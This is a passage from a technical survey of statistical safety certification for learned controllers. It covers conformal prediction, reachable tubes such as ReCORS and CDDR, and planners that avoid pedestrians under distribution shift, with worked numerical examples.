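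Using one sample both to choose the threshold and to certify it makes a false certificate more likely, because a designer who tries many thresholds may find one with an acceptable count by luck. The designer can fix this by drawing a fresh sample for the final threshold, or by dividing β by the number of thresholds tried, which for 100 thresholds raises the required number of samples from 6,905 to 11,508. The 2022 procedure draws a new batch in each round but stops at the first clean one, so over four rounds the chance of a false certificate could reach 4β. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop and leaves a guarantee for the complete procedure to future work.

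### Recovering more of the safe set

If the whole state space shares one threshold, errors in one region shrink the safe set everywhere. In the undertrained car example, most failures occurred near a single heading. Lin and Bansal trained a second network to predict where rollouts would fail, sorted the states into ten groups by its output, and gave each group its own threshold. The recovered safe set grew by 35 percent.

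Their 2023 paper instead retrains the safety value on the results of rollouts. The training weights overly pessimistic errors at only a thousandth of the optimistic ones, since the optimistic errors cause the violations. With ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the certified volumes were:

| System | State variables | Original network | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars avoiding collisions | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
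| Rocket reaching a landing zone | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the network. Sampling can reject a bad safety value but can't improve it, and no threshold gave the original network a certifiable set.

Smith and colleagues recover states during operation instead. When a simulated racing drone leaves the certified set, their program samples starting states in a ball around the nearest point on the set's edge and shrinks the ball until no rollout fails. The drone may use its learned policy inside the ball and otherwise switches to a model-based planner. *ConDR* (2026) intervenes during training, adding a margin to the network's training equation so that the network's errors tend to be cautious.

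### An ensemble of safety filters

DeepReach needs the equations of motion for training. When engineers can only run the system and observe the outcome, Wang and colleagues recommend using reinforcement learning to learn the safety value by trial and error. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) trains five such values, each from different random starting weights, for a simulated car that must overtake one vehicle without hitting an oncoming one. The simulated system has ten state variables.

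Each value was calibrated on 10,000 states, one from each recorded trajectory. The nonconformity score is the learned value minus the value the fallback policy achieves in a rollout. Subtracting the conformal threshold from the learned value gives a lower bound on the safety value. The ensemble allows the planner's action if at least one of the five lower bounds for the next state is positive. Otherwise it uses the fallback policy of the member with the highest bound, and repeats the choice at every step.

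Taking the highest of five bounds reintroduces the optimizer's curse. At α = 0.06, each bound is wrong at most 6 percent of the time on average over exchangeable cases, but the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 30 percent. The calibration therefore gives little assurance about the ensemble's choice.

In 50 trials, the car violated its safety constraints 46 percent of the time without a filter. With a single filter the rate ranged from 2 to 22 percent, averaging 8 percent, and with the ensemble it was 4 percent. Tabbara and colleagues describe the ensemble as matching its best member, although the ensemble failed twice and that member once. Fifty trials are too few to tell which is safer, because by the binomial bound at 95 percent confidence, the true rate could be as high as 12 percent for the ensemble and 9 percent for its best member. The ensemble's practical advantage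 is that the designer does not have to know beforehand which member is bad.

The worst member also had the largest conformal margin. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the margin triggered its fallback policy too early, in states unlike those the policy was trained on. The wider margin, though nominally more cautious, may therefore have made the car less safe. The calibration trajectories came from a filter without the margin, so adding it caused a policy-induced shift.

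They remedy this by testing the finished filter. They fix all thresholds, run the complete system from new random starting states, and count the trajectories that fail. The same Beta distribution describes the probability that a new trajectory is safe. This test certifies the combination of planner, filter and fallback policy, whereas Lin and Bansal's rollouts test only the fallback policy from the moment it takes over.

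### What the certificate covers

All of these methods learn the safety value, but the rollouts must come from the true dynamics or from a simulator the designer can trust. If the simulator is a learned model, the certificate applies only to the simulator. With the earlier model that overrates the car's brakes, every simulated rollout from 9.5 m at 10 m/s stops before the wall, but the real car hits it every time. More samples would only raise confidence in the wrong answer. The same problem arises when the simulator leaves out disturbances, and Lin and Bansal list worst-case disturbances as future work.

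The limit ε also applies only to the distribution from which the designer sampled the states. With uniform sampling, it bounds the unsafe share of the set's volume. A vehicle in use does not visit that volume evenly, and a planner that repeatedly triggers its safety filter spends much of its time near the edge of the set, where errors in the learned value are most likely to matter. If some states are 50 times as common in operation as in the sample, a certified rate of 0.1 percent allows a failure rate of up to 5 percent.

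Sampling can miss small regions entirely. In a space with nine variables, a region that spans a tenth of each variable's range occupies a billionth of the volume. The chance that any of 6,905 uniform samples falls inside it is about 7 in a million. The system could still enter that region often, for example if it corresponds to a junction that three cars cross every morning.

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* that closing such gaps can take a very large number of samples. They study the related task of using the endpoints of sampled trajectories to recover the shape of the set that a system can reach after time T. In the worst case, the number of samples needed to locate every part of that set to within a distance r grows roughly as (e^(LT)/r)ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables and L limits how fast neighboring trajectories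 can separate. With nine variables, halving r multiplies the number of samples by 512. In their experiments, a search aimed at the poorly covered parts of the set needed fewer samples, but the number still grew steeply with n.

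## Reachable tubes from a learned simulator: ReCORS and CDDR

A designer who has no trustworthy simulator can learn one from recorded trajectories. The learned model only predicts the system's path, so the designer also needs to estimate how far the real system may stray from it, using held-out recordings of the real system. Widening the predicted path at each step by a calibrated error radius gives a reachable tube. If the tube does not touch the failure set, the policy is safe from that start, except in the fraction of cases where the real trajectory leaves the tube.

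### A predicted path and its margin

Hashemi, Qin and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference*, set out the basic recipe in 2023:

1. Record many independent trajectories of the real system, each K steps long and each from a random start.
2. Train a neural network on some of them to predict the next state, and chain K copies so that it predicts the whole path from the start.
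3. Compute a set that contains every path the network can output as the start varies over the starting region.
4. On the held-out trajectories, record the error in each state variable at each step, and choose a conformal threshold for each of these errors.
5. Widen the set from step 3 by the thresholds.

When the car brakes from 10 m/s at 15 m from the wall, the learned model overestimates its braking and predicts a distance from the wall of 7.75 m after one second and 5.9 m at rest. If the held-out errors give radii of 0.4 m and 1.2 m, the tube runs from 7.35 to 8.15 m after one second and from 4.7 to 7.1 m at rest. The tube contains the true distances, 7.5 m and 5 m, and doesn't touch the wall.

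The calibration compares the real state at step k with the state the model predicts after k steps of using its own predictions as inputs. The radius therefore includes the accumulated errors and doesn't require knowing the Lipschitz constant in the earlier bound on compounding errors.

This method needs a lot of data because it has a separate threshold for every variable at every step. Hashemi and colleagues combined the thresholds with a union bound, which adds up the error probabilities. Their cruise-control example has 6 variables and 50 steps, so it has 300 thresholds. To keep the total error at 1 percent, each threshold may fail only once in 30,000 cases. That requires at least 29,999 calibration trajectories, and they used 40,000. Their quadcopter example has 12 variables over the same 50 steps and would need 59,999 trajectories, but they again used 40,000. By the conformal formula,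 40,000 trajectories support a failure probability of 1.5 percent instead of the 1 percent they state. A successor, *PCA-DDReach* (2025), uses principal component analysis to make the widening less conservative.

### One score for the whole trajectory

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, replaced the separate thresholds with one. Each trajectory gets the score

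s = max(w₁e₁, w₂e₂, …, w_T e_T),

where e_t is the size of the prediction error at step t and w_t is a weight. A conformal threshold q on this score gives the tube a radius of q/w_t at step t. The real trajectory stays within all T radii with probability at least 1 − α, and the number of calibration trajectories no longer depends on T.

Suppose typical errors at three successive steps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 m, and the weights are 10, 5 and 2.5. A trajectory with errors of 0.15, 0.2 and 0.6 m scores max(1.5, 1, 1.5) = 1.5. With a threshold of 2, the tube's radii are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 m. Equal weights would make the tube as wide at the first step as at the last, and the late errors, which are usually the largest, would set that width. Cleaveland and colleagues choose the weights by minimizing the threshold. They do this on a separate part of the calibration data, because using the same trajectories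 for the weights and the threshold would break exchangeability.

They tested the method on predictions of pedestrians' paths over 20 steps and a fighter jet's altitude over 25. The target was 95 percent coverage of whole trajectories. The single score covered 95.6 percent of the pedestrian trajectories and 95.3 percent of the jet's, while the union bound covered 99.5 and 99.3 percent. The union bound covered more because its tubes were wider, which leaves a planner less room.

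A union bound wastes room when errors at different steps occur together. A pedestrian who turns unexpectedly is far from their predicted position at every later step, and the union bound counts that one error many times. If the errors at 20 steps were independent and each step had a miss rate of exactly 0.25 percent, the bound would waste very little, since all 20 would be covered with probability 0.9975²⁰, or 95.1 percent, almost exactly the target. The loss was larger for pedestrians than for the jet. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute this to the longer tail of the pedestrian errors, since the union bound has to cover errors far into that tail at every step.

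### Training a policy that is easy to verify

A calibrated tube is of little use if it is too wide, or if the policy passes so close to obstacles that any margin touches them. ReCORS, published by Ma and colleagues in February 2026, addresses both problems by training the policy together with the model and its error bounds. It trains four neural networks. One predicts the next state, one chooses the actions, and one predicts how large the error may be in each variable of the predicted state. The fourth, called the critic, estimates future reward and helps train the policy, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

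In each round of training, ReCORS collects trajectories with the current policy and refits the dynamics model to them, giving more weight to errors in variables that appear in the safety constraints. In CartPole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole, the pole may tilt by at most 0.2 radians and the cart may move at most 2.4 m from the center. If each limit is treated as a pair of one-sided constraints, the weighting formula multiplies a squared error in tilt by 36, one in position by about 2, and one in the speed of either the cart or the pole by 1.

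ReCORS then updates the critic, then the policy and the error network together. The error network learns to predict bounds that are narrow but still cover a fraction 1 − α of the observed transitions. The policy learns to earn reward while keeping the widened prediction out of the failure set for a given number of steps. That number increases by one when the policy meets the safety target, or after a fixed number of rounds.

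The bounds learned in training carry no guarantee, because the networks have adapted to the same data. For the final check, Ma and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 new trajectories at α = 0.1. For the single-score method, they used 100 of these to choose the weights and 900 to set the threshold. They then computed tubes from 2,000 more starting states and counted how many of the tubes stayed clear of the failure set.

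The seven test settings were CartPole, lane following, a two-dimensional quadrotor, a three-dimensional quadrotor, a car that drives to a goal among hazards, a two-legged runner with a speed limit, and a two-dimensional quadrotor that had to keep its distance from moving obstacles. Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five other safe reinforcement learning methods. In CartPole, none of the five gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, or one second of simulated time, while ReCORS guaranteed safety with high probability through at least 50 steps.

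A policy can have a high verified probability of safety while barely attempting its task, as happened with the quadrotors. Two of the competing methods, RESPO and CRPO, matched ReCORS over long horizons in the two settings with fixed obstacles, but their drones had learned to stay almost where they started and earned almost no reward. RESPO did the same among the moving obstacles. Staying nearly still makes a drone easy to predict and unlikely to hit anything. The ReCORS drones flew toward the goal and earned much more reward with comparable guarantees. With the two-legged runner, CRPO and a method called PPOLag earned more reward than ReCORS but had weaker verified safety.

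The single score helped less here than in Cleaveland and colleagues' tests. In most settings it verified about as many starts as the union bound, and in the two-dimensional quadrotor the union bound did better. Ma and colleagues explain that the error bounds varied little over time, so the best weights were nearly equal. But equal weights alone do not make the methods equivalent. Over 50 steps, the union bound uses the second-largest of 1,000 errors at each step, while the single score uses the 811th smallest of 900 trajectory scores. These choices give similar results only if the largest errors are not much larger than the rest, or if most tubes clear the failure set by a wide margin.

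### What the ReCORS theorem needs

Ma and colleagues turn the count of verified starts into a probability that the policy stays safe. Let v̂ be the fraction of N sampled starts whose tubes avoid the failure set. Their Theorem 1 gives

P(safe) ≥ (v̂ − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1−α) · (1−δ).

The square-root term allows for having sampled only N starts, and δ is the probability that this allowance is too small. With N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the term equals 0.030. If all 2,000 starts pass, the bound is 0.970 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.83, which is the highest bound the theorem can give any policy with these settings.

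A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes 90 percent coverage from every starting state, while split conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starts. In the CartPole example from Ma and colleagues, the equations contain no random disturbance and the policy is deterministic, so the start determines the whole trajectory. That trajectory either stays in its tube or leaves it, so the coverage at each start is either 100 percent or zero. A threshold that covers 90 percent of starts therefore gives the other 10 percent no coverage.

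More calibration data would not fix this. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates an earlier theorem for inputs that vary continuously, as CartPole's starting states do. If a method guarantees coverage at every input without assumptions about the distribution, its prediction intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input. This is because finite data can never rule out that the system behaves differently at one particular starting state.

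A weaker aim is to cover every group of starts that makes up at least a tenth of the total. A designer can achieve this by dividing the permitted error by ten, so 90 percent coverage in each such group requires 99 percent overall. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method does essentially better if it has to protect every possible group of that size. Lower overall coverage can be enough if the designer restricts the groups in advance, for example to sets of neighboring starts. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reviews other approaches, which add assumptions about the distribution of the scores.

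ReCORS can do without coverage at every start. A trajectory can fail only if its tube did not pass the check or if the trajectory left its tube. Let v be the probability that the tube from a random start passes. The first event then has probability 1 − v, the second has probability at most α, and the probability of failure is at most their sum. So

P(safe) ≥ v − α.

The theorem's product would give v(1−α), apart from the allowances for sampling. The two agree when every tube passes, but otherwise the product is too high. Suppose half of the tubes pass, and the 10 percent of trajectories that leave their tubes all belong to that half and crash. If every start that fails the check also leads to a crash, the policy is safe in 40 percent of cases, while the product gives 45 percent.

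For a guarantee about the actual calibration set, α must include a margin for an unlucky draw. With 900 trajectories and a target of 10 percent, the realized miss rate is at most about 12 percent with 97.5 percent confidence. If all 2,000 starts pass, the exact binomial bound puts v at 0.998 or more with the same confidence. Together, these bounds give a safety probability of at least 0.88 with 95 percent confidence, above the theorem's 0.83. If only half the starts pass, the corrected bound is 0.36, below the theorem's 0.40.

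A much simpler way to estimate the failure rate is to count failures among the 1,000 calibration trajectories, since these are runs of the finished policy in the real environment. If none failed, the binomial bound from the DeepReach case would certify the policy as at least 99.7 percent safe with 95 percent confidence. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) also favors counting violations when the set is already fixed. By its formulas, 1,000 samples without a violation limit the violation rate to 0.30 percent with 95 percent confidence, while a conformal bound that allows for every possible number of violations gives 0.99 percent.

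But tubes also let an operator reject individual starts that look dangerous, whereas a count of failures gives one rate for all starts. Engineers can check an existing tube against a new obstacle without collecting more trajectories, provided the policy doesn't react to the obstacle.

### Calibration for more than one controller

The ReCORS tube belongs to one policy, and another controller would produce different trajectories and possibly different errors. Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability (CDDR), the method that Huang and colleagues first published in March 2026, reduces this dependence for linear systems. It assumes that the real system follows

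x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k),

where x is the state, u is the control input and w is random noise. The designer does not know the matrices A and B or any bound on the noise, and estimates the matrices from training trajectories by least squares.

For each calibration trajectory, CDDR starts the estimated model from the recorded first state and applies the recorded inputs. It divides the error in each variable at each step by that error's standard deviation in the training data. The trajectory's score is the largest of these normalized errors. With 100 calibration trajectories, the threshold is the second-largest score. This guarantees, with 95 percent confidence, that the calibration set actually drawn gives at least 95 percent coverage.

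CDDR builds the tube by first computing all the states the model can reach from the permitted starts with any sequence of permitted inputs. It then widens this set in each variable by the threshold times that variable's standard deviation. The model's predictions stay inside the unwidened set for any controller whose inputs stay in the permitted range. Switching between such controllers can therefore reduce coverage only by making large prediction errors more common.

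In a linear system, the error has two parts. One is accumulated noise, which doesn't depend on the starting state or the controller. The other comes from errors in the estimated matrices and depends on where the system goes. Suppose the true system is x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k) + w(k), and the estimated coefficient is 0.88. After one step, the wrong coefficient adds 0.02 to the error from x = 1 and 0.2 from x = 10. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a calibration near x = 1 works well for other states near 1 but underestimates the errors near 10.

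Huang and colleagues correct for model error by raising the threshold from q to q + 2ρ, where ρ is an upper bound on the second part of the normalized error over all permitted starts and inputs. The guarantee then holds for every permitted controller. One ρ allows for model error that happened to cancel some of the noise during calibration, and the other for model error that adds to the noise in the new trajectory. But ρ depends on the true matrices, and they leave estimating it from data to future work.

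Their experiments tested the uncorrected tube on a simulated system with five state variables, over five steps of 0.05 seconds. They trained on 100 trajectories and calibrated on another 100. For comparison, they also calibrated two kinds of tube directly on the states. One measured how far a state fell outside the model's predicted set, and the other used boxes around the average training trajectory. The table gives the percentage of test trajectories that stayed inside each tube, averaged over 20 calibration sets:

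| Test trajectories | CDDR | Direct, with model | Direct, without model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as calibration | 100.00 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Starts only at the corners of the permitted region | 99.98 | 62.1 | 73.8 |
| Feedback controller instead of random inputs | 100.00 | 97.0 | 83.0 |
| Corner start and constant extreme input | 100.00 | 66.7 | 11.3 |

Direct calibration fails because its score depends on where the trajectory lies in the predicted set. A trajectory through the middle can undergo a large disturbance and still score zero. If most calibration trajectories run through the middle, the threshold is too small for a controller that drives the system along the edge.

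CDDR's final set had about six times the volume of the directly calibrated ones. Its coverage was almost 100 percent against a target of 95, so the tube is wider than it needs to be, and a safety filter based on it would raise more false alarms. The changes in the test were also fairly mild. Each state variable started between 0.9 and 1.1, and the inputs stayed between 9.75 and 10.25, which left the model error little room to grow. The results support using one calibration for different controllers within a narrow, known range, but they don't show what happens outside it.

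The training-conditional guarantee worked as the theory predicts. The fraction of trajectories scoring below the threshold fell short of 95 percent in only 3.7 percent of 1,000 repeated calibrations. The higher threshold made the final volume 27 percent larger than the marginal threshold did with 100 calibration trajectories, and 6 percent larger with 1,000. When Huang and colleagues extended the horizon to 50 steps, the same 100 trajectories were still enough.

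The choice of score had a much larger effect on the volume. Calibrating the error of a single step and adding a new margin at every step made the final set 11 times larger. When one variable had 20 times as much noise as the others, leaving out the division by standard deviations made the set 554 times larger. An older method, which keeps every model that is consistent with the data and a known noise bound, gave sets 2.6 times as large as CDDR's for one kind of noise and 47 million times as large for another. But its sets cover every noise sequence within the bound, while CDDR's may leave out 5 percent of trajectories.

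CDDR also works for nonlinear systems, using a separate local linear model for each time step. The coverage guarantee still holds for new trajectories from the calibration distribution, and in a test with two state variables and no control input, the tube covered 99.96 percent of trajectories. But CDDR loses its main advantage, because the argument for extending the guarantee to other controllers no longer holds when the effect of a disturbance can depend on the system's state. A designer who replaces the linear model with a neural world model should therefore expect the guarantee to hold only for the starting states and the controller used in calibration.

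### Probability and shape

ReCORS and CDDR both bound the probability that a trajectory leaves the tube, but the tube may still differ in shape from the true reachable set. Suppose a robot passes a pillar on the left in 199 of 200 runs and on the right in the other. A tube that contains only the left-hand route holds 99.5 percent of the probability and satisfies a 99 percent guarantee, but it omits the right-hand route, which may be meters away.

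Liu and colleagues, whose July 2026 paper on the limits of sampling supplied the worst-case sample counts for DeepReach, measure this kind of error by the Hausdorff distance. It is the greatest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other. In the example, it is roughly the distance between the two routes, however rarely the robot takes the one on the right. Liu and colleagues show that high probability coverage also ensures a small Hausdorff distance under four conditions:

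- The set of starting states has no thin spikes or cusps. Each of its points lies in a ball of some fixed radius that fits entirely inside the set.
- The dynamics are Lipschitz with constant L, so two trajectories that start close together are at most e^(LT) times as far apart after time T.
- The sampling distribution does not neglect any part of the starting set. Its density is everywhere at least a fixed fraction of the uniform density.
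- The estimated set extends no more than a known distance beyond the true one.

Under the first three conditions, every ball of a given radius around a reachable state has at least a certain probability of containing a sampled endpoint. An estimated set that misses such a ball completely therefore leaves out at least that much probability. If it leaves out less, every reachable state is within that radius of the estimated set. The fourth condition limits how far the estimated set can extend beyond the reachable states, which matters because a set that covers the whole space also has perfect coverage.

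The required probability approaches 1 quickly as the dimension grows. Suppose the starts are uniformly distributed in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the dynamics at most double distances. Liu and colleagues' formula then gives a ball of radius r around any reachable state a probability of at least (r/4)ⁿ. In two dimensions, 99 percent coverage locates every reachable state to within 0.4. In six dimensions, it locates them only to within about 1.9, nearly the largest radius the reachable set could have. Locating every state to within 0.1 in six dimensions would take a miss rate below 2.4 in ten billion, for which split conformal prediction needs more than four billion calibration trajectories.

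These are worst-case figures, but the number of samples needed also grows with dimension in practice. Liu and colleagues estimated the reachable sets of simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints. According to their fitted curves, halving the Hausdorff error took about 12 times as many samples for the two-joint arm, which has four state variables, and about 65 times as many for the four-joint arm, which has eight. A search that targeted poorly covered regions reduced these factors to about 7 and 23.

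The coverage guarantee limits how often a trajectory leaves the tube, so a designer who only wants to limit how often a robot crashes under the calibration conditions does not need the tube's exact shape. The shape matters when those conditions change. If someone puts a box on the left of the pillar, the robot may start passing on the right every time, outside a tube that was 99.5 percent reliable before the change. The theorem of Liu and colleagues applies to systems under a fixed policy, such as those that ReCORS verifies, but not to tubes that allow for many controllers, such as CDDR's. For those tubes, the probability of a region also depends on how the designer samples the control inputs, and a dangerous region may have almost zero probability.

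## Planning among pedestrians, and what happens when the planner changes the data

The tubes in ReCORS and CDDR surround the predicted path of the controlled system. In traffic, a car's own motion is usually easy to predict, but where other people will go is much less certain. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) puts calibrated margins around the predicted positions of pedestrians and plans the car's route outside them. Its guarantee assumes that the pedestrians don't react to the car, an assumption several later methods try to remove.

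### Staying outside the predicted regions

The planner is a model-predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. At every step it does the following:

1. Observe the positions of the car and the pedestrians.
2. Predict the pedestrians' next positions with a neural network trained on recorded paths.
3. Draw a circle around each predicted position, with a radius calibrated for that many steps ahead.
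4. Find the cheapest sequence of controls that keeps the car a set safety distance away from every circle.
5. Apply the first control and return to step 1.

The nonconformity score of a recorded scene is the largest distance between any pedestrian's predicted and actual position. If the calibrated radius is 0.4 m and the safety distance is 1 m, the car stays at least 1.4 m from each predicted position. A pedestrian within 0.4 m of their predicted position is then at least 1 m from the car.

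If step 4 always has a solution, the car keeps its safety distance through all T steps of a mission with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof needs only the circles for one step ahead, because the car replaces the rest of each plan before carrying it out. There is one such circle for each of the T steps, so the proof uses a union bound and allows each circle an error probability of δ/T. If δ is 5 percent and the mission has 20 steps, each circle is allowed 0.25 percent, which requires at least 399 calibration trajectories. A mission of 120 steps would require at least 2,399.

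Lindemann and colleagues first simulated three pedestrians over 20 steps, with 2,000 calibration trajectories. The circles drawn at the start contained the pedestrians at every step in 498 of 500 test scenes (99.6 percent), above the target of 95 percent. In a second test, a simulated car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians and violated its safety distance in one of 100 runs.

That result is consistent with the 5 percent limit, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. The calibration spread the permitted error over 30 steps and the mission lasted 60, so the union bound for the full mission is 10 percent. For each number of steps ahead, the controller also used the smallest radius calculated for any time in the mission. When no plan satisfied the distance constraint, the controller could violate it with a penalty.

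### How the planner invalidates its own calibration

The guarantee holds only if the car's actions do not change the distribution of pedestrian paths. Lindemann and colleagues consider this approximately true when the car drives cautiously. Their tests could not show whether pedestrians would react to the car, because the controller drove among pedestrian paths collected beforehand.

Suppose engineers record pedestrians around a car that always stops for them. People walk straight across, and the calibrated radius is 0.5 m. A planner using this radius doesn't always stop and sometimes passes 1.5 m in front of people. Some of them halt or step back, which puts them up to 0.9 m from their predicted positions. The new paths are no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones, and the radius is too small. Recalibrating gives a radius of 0.9 m, but the planner then drives differently, and people's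 reactions change again. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) call this shift, which the planner's own policy causes, an endogenous distribution shift.

The planner's effect on the data can be large. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, and deliberately left this reaction out of the predictor. A single calibration gave a radius of about 0.54, but the planner eventually needed about 0.78. With the smaller radius, the pedestrian stayed inside the predicted region in almost none of the runs, against a target of 90 percent. The calibration therefore no longer supports any claim about safety, although leaving the region doesn't necessarily mean a collision, especially when the pedestrian is moving away.

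Recalibrating after every batch of runs also failed at first. The car started with a very wide radius and stayed far from the pedestrian, who barely reacted. The next calibration therefore gave a smaller radius, which let the car pass closer but was too small to cover the pedestrian's reaction at that distance. Coverage fell to nearly zero and recovered only once the radius had settled.

### Reweighting the data or widening the regions

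If engineers know exactly how the new policy differs from the old one, they can reweight the calibration data. Weighted conformal prediction weights each case by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The threshold then has to cover a fraction 1 − α of the total weight, including the weight of the new case.

For example, suppose the old policy passed behind pedestrians with probability 0.9 and in front of them with probability 0.1. The data contain 89 encounters in which it passed behind and 10 in which it passed in front, and every prediction error from passing in front was larger than every error from passing behind. At α = 0.1, the ordinary threshold is the 90th smallest error, which is the smallest error from passing in front. If the new policy chooses each maneuver half the time, each encounter from passing in front gets a weight of 0.5/0.1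 = 5, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The threshold then rises to the ninth smallest of the ten errors from passing in front.

Weighting each recorded trajectory by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one restores marginal coverage under the new policy, if people respond to each maneuver as they did before. The ratios must be exact, because any estimation error removes the guarantee. The old policy must also have had some chance of taking every action that the new one takes. This rules out most planners that compute a single best route, since the old planner would never have driven the new route. Even with randomized policies, long episodes are a problem because the ratios at each step multiply. A ratio of 1.5 at each of 20 steps gives a trajectory a weight of about 3,300, so a few recordings could determine the threshold.

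A designer who doesn't know the ratios can assume a limit on the shift and widen the regions enough to maintain coverage under every distribution within that limit. Lindemann and colleagues suggest this for pedestrians who react. The simplest version measures the shift by total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. If the shift changes no probability by more than 0.03, regions calibrated for 98 percent coverage will still have at least 95 percent coverage. But the designer cannot verify from data collected under the old policy that 0.03 is large enough.

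Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, combine such a robust threshold with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates synthetic data. The threshold allows for the difference between the model's distribution and the real one. In a pedestrian simulator, their planner remained safe under several kinds of shift, but its guarantee still depends on a limit on that difference.

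### Updating after each error

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about the shift. It adjusts the error level after every prediction:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − e(t)).

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is the learning rate, and e(t) is 1 if the last region missed and 0 otherwise. With α = γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.0475 and widens the next region, while a hit raises it by 0.0025. One miss therefore cancels 19 hits, which holds the long-run miss rate near one in 20.

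Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) built a planner on this rule in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*. If the planner always finds a solution, the probability of being safe, averaged over T steps, is at least

1 − α − (α(0) + γ)/(Tγ).

With the values above and a starting level of 0.05, the last term is 2/T. The guaranteed average is 94.8 percent over 1,000 steps but only 85 percent over 20. A learning rate of 0.005 lowers the 20-step guarantee to 40 percent.

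The average is also over steps instead of trips. A robot that is unsafe at one step of every 20-step trip satisfies a 95 percent guarantee of this kind, whereas Lindemann and colleagues' guarantee allows a violation in only one trip out of 20.

Dixit and colleagues tested the planner in simulations of a drone avoiding a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 runs per error level. At α = 0.05, the planner found a feasible plan in 80.9 percent of cases, and the drone avoided the frisbee in all of them. Two earlier methods found plans in 90.3 and 97.6 percent of cases, also without a hit, but kept the drone much farther from the frisbee on average. Dixit and colleagues attribute the planner's failures to find a plan to sudden jumps in the size of the regions when the learning rate is too high, and suggest adding a backup controller. The test shows that the regions adapt to a changing prediction error, but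 the frisbee does not react to the drone.

*Conformal Decision Theory*, by Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), applies a similar update to the robot's behavior and omits the prediction regions. A number λ sets how boldly the robot acts, and each decision results in a loss ℓ between 0 and 1:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ε − ℓ(t)).

Losses above the target ε make the robot more cautious. This can waste less room than a prediction region, because an uncertain prediction about someone on the far side of a square does not affect the loss. The theorem needs a sufficiently cautious setting, λ_safe, at which the average loss over K steps stays within the target whatever other people do. The average loss after t steps is then at most

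ε + ((λ(1) − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

Suppose a loss of 1 means a collision, ε is 0.02, and the terms in the large bracket add up to 15. The bound then permits 17 collisions in the first 100 steps, and 15 of these would remain even if ε were zero. The bound holds for any sequence of events, including pedestrians' reactions to the robot, but it becomes useful only after many steps.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested a simulated robot among recorded pedestrians from the Stanford Drone Dataset. At every learning rate, the robot reached its goal faster than a planner based on adaptive conformal inference. When the learning rate was too low, however, the robot became cautious too late and collided with people.

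### Limiting how much people can react

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow for the reaction before the new policy drives. Their planner starts with a radius known to be safe, runs one policy for an episode of many trips, and recalibrates. The next radius must cover the newly calibrated radius q plus the farthest that the coming change of policy could move the pedestrian. They bound this movement by κ times the change in radius. The factor κ combines how strongly the radius affects the car's controls with how strongly the controls affect the pedestrian. If q is smaller than the current radius r, the smallest valid choice is

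new radius = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

With r = 2 m, q = 0.5 m and κ = 0.5, the new radius is 1 m. Shrinking the radius by 1 m could move the pedestrian another 0.5 m from the predicted path, and adding this to the calibrated 0.5 m gives 1 m.

This gives training-conditional coverage for every episode, including the first one after a change. The tests required at least 90 percent of trips to be safe, with 95 percent confidence over the draw of the calibration data. In the simulation with one pedestrian, the method kept coverage at the target while the radius shrank to about 0.78. In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others, and the safety radius fell from 8 m to 3.82 m after one update, then to about 1 m. There were no collisions, but the simpler methods had none either, because the other drones had learned to avoid them and hardly changed their behavior.

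κ is hard to find. The theorem requires an upper limit on the pedestrian's reaction and assumes that a small change in the car's controls has a proportionally small effect. A person deciding whether to cross may not behave like that, since a slightly faster car can turn a "go" into a "stop". κ can be estimated from data, but an estimate that is too low invalidates the guarantee. The theory also requires κ below 1/3 for the radius to converge, although the radius settled in the drone test with κ set to 0.6.

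Binny and Dixit instead repeat the calibration and give conditions under which it converges. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that convergence of an iterative calibration does not ensure coverage after each update. The paper uses a bound on the change in scores, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do, and extends the calculation to several cooperating agents.

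### Using a trusted policy to limit a new one

The other methods adjust a margin to suit the policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the acceptable failure rate and calculates how far a new policy may depart from a trusted one. Both policies must choose actions at random with known probabilities, as a language model does when it generates text.

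Let π₀(a) be the probability that the trusted policy takes action a, and π(a) the probability under the new policy. The limited policy takes each action with a probability proportional to

min{ π(a), β·π₀(a) }.

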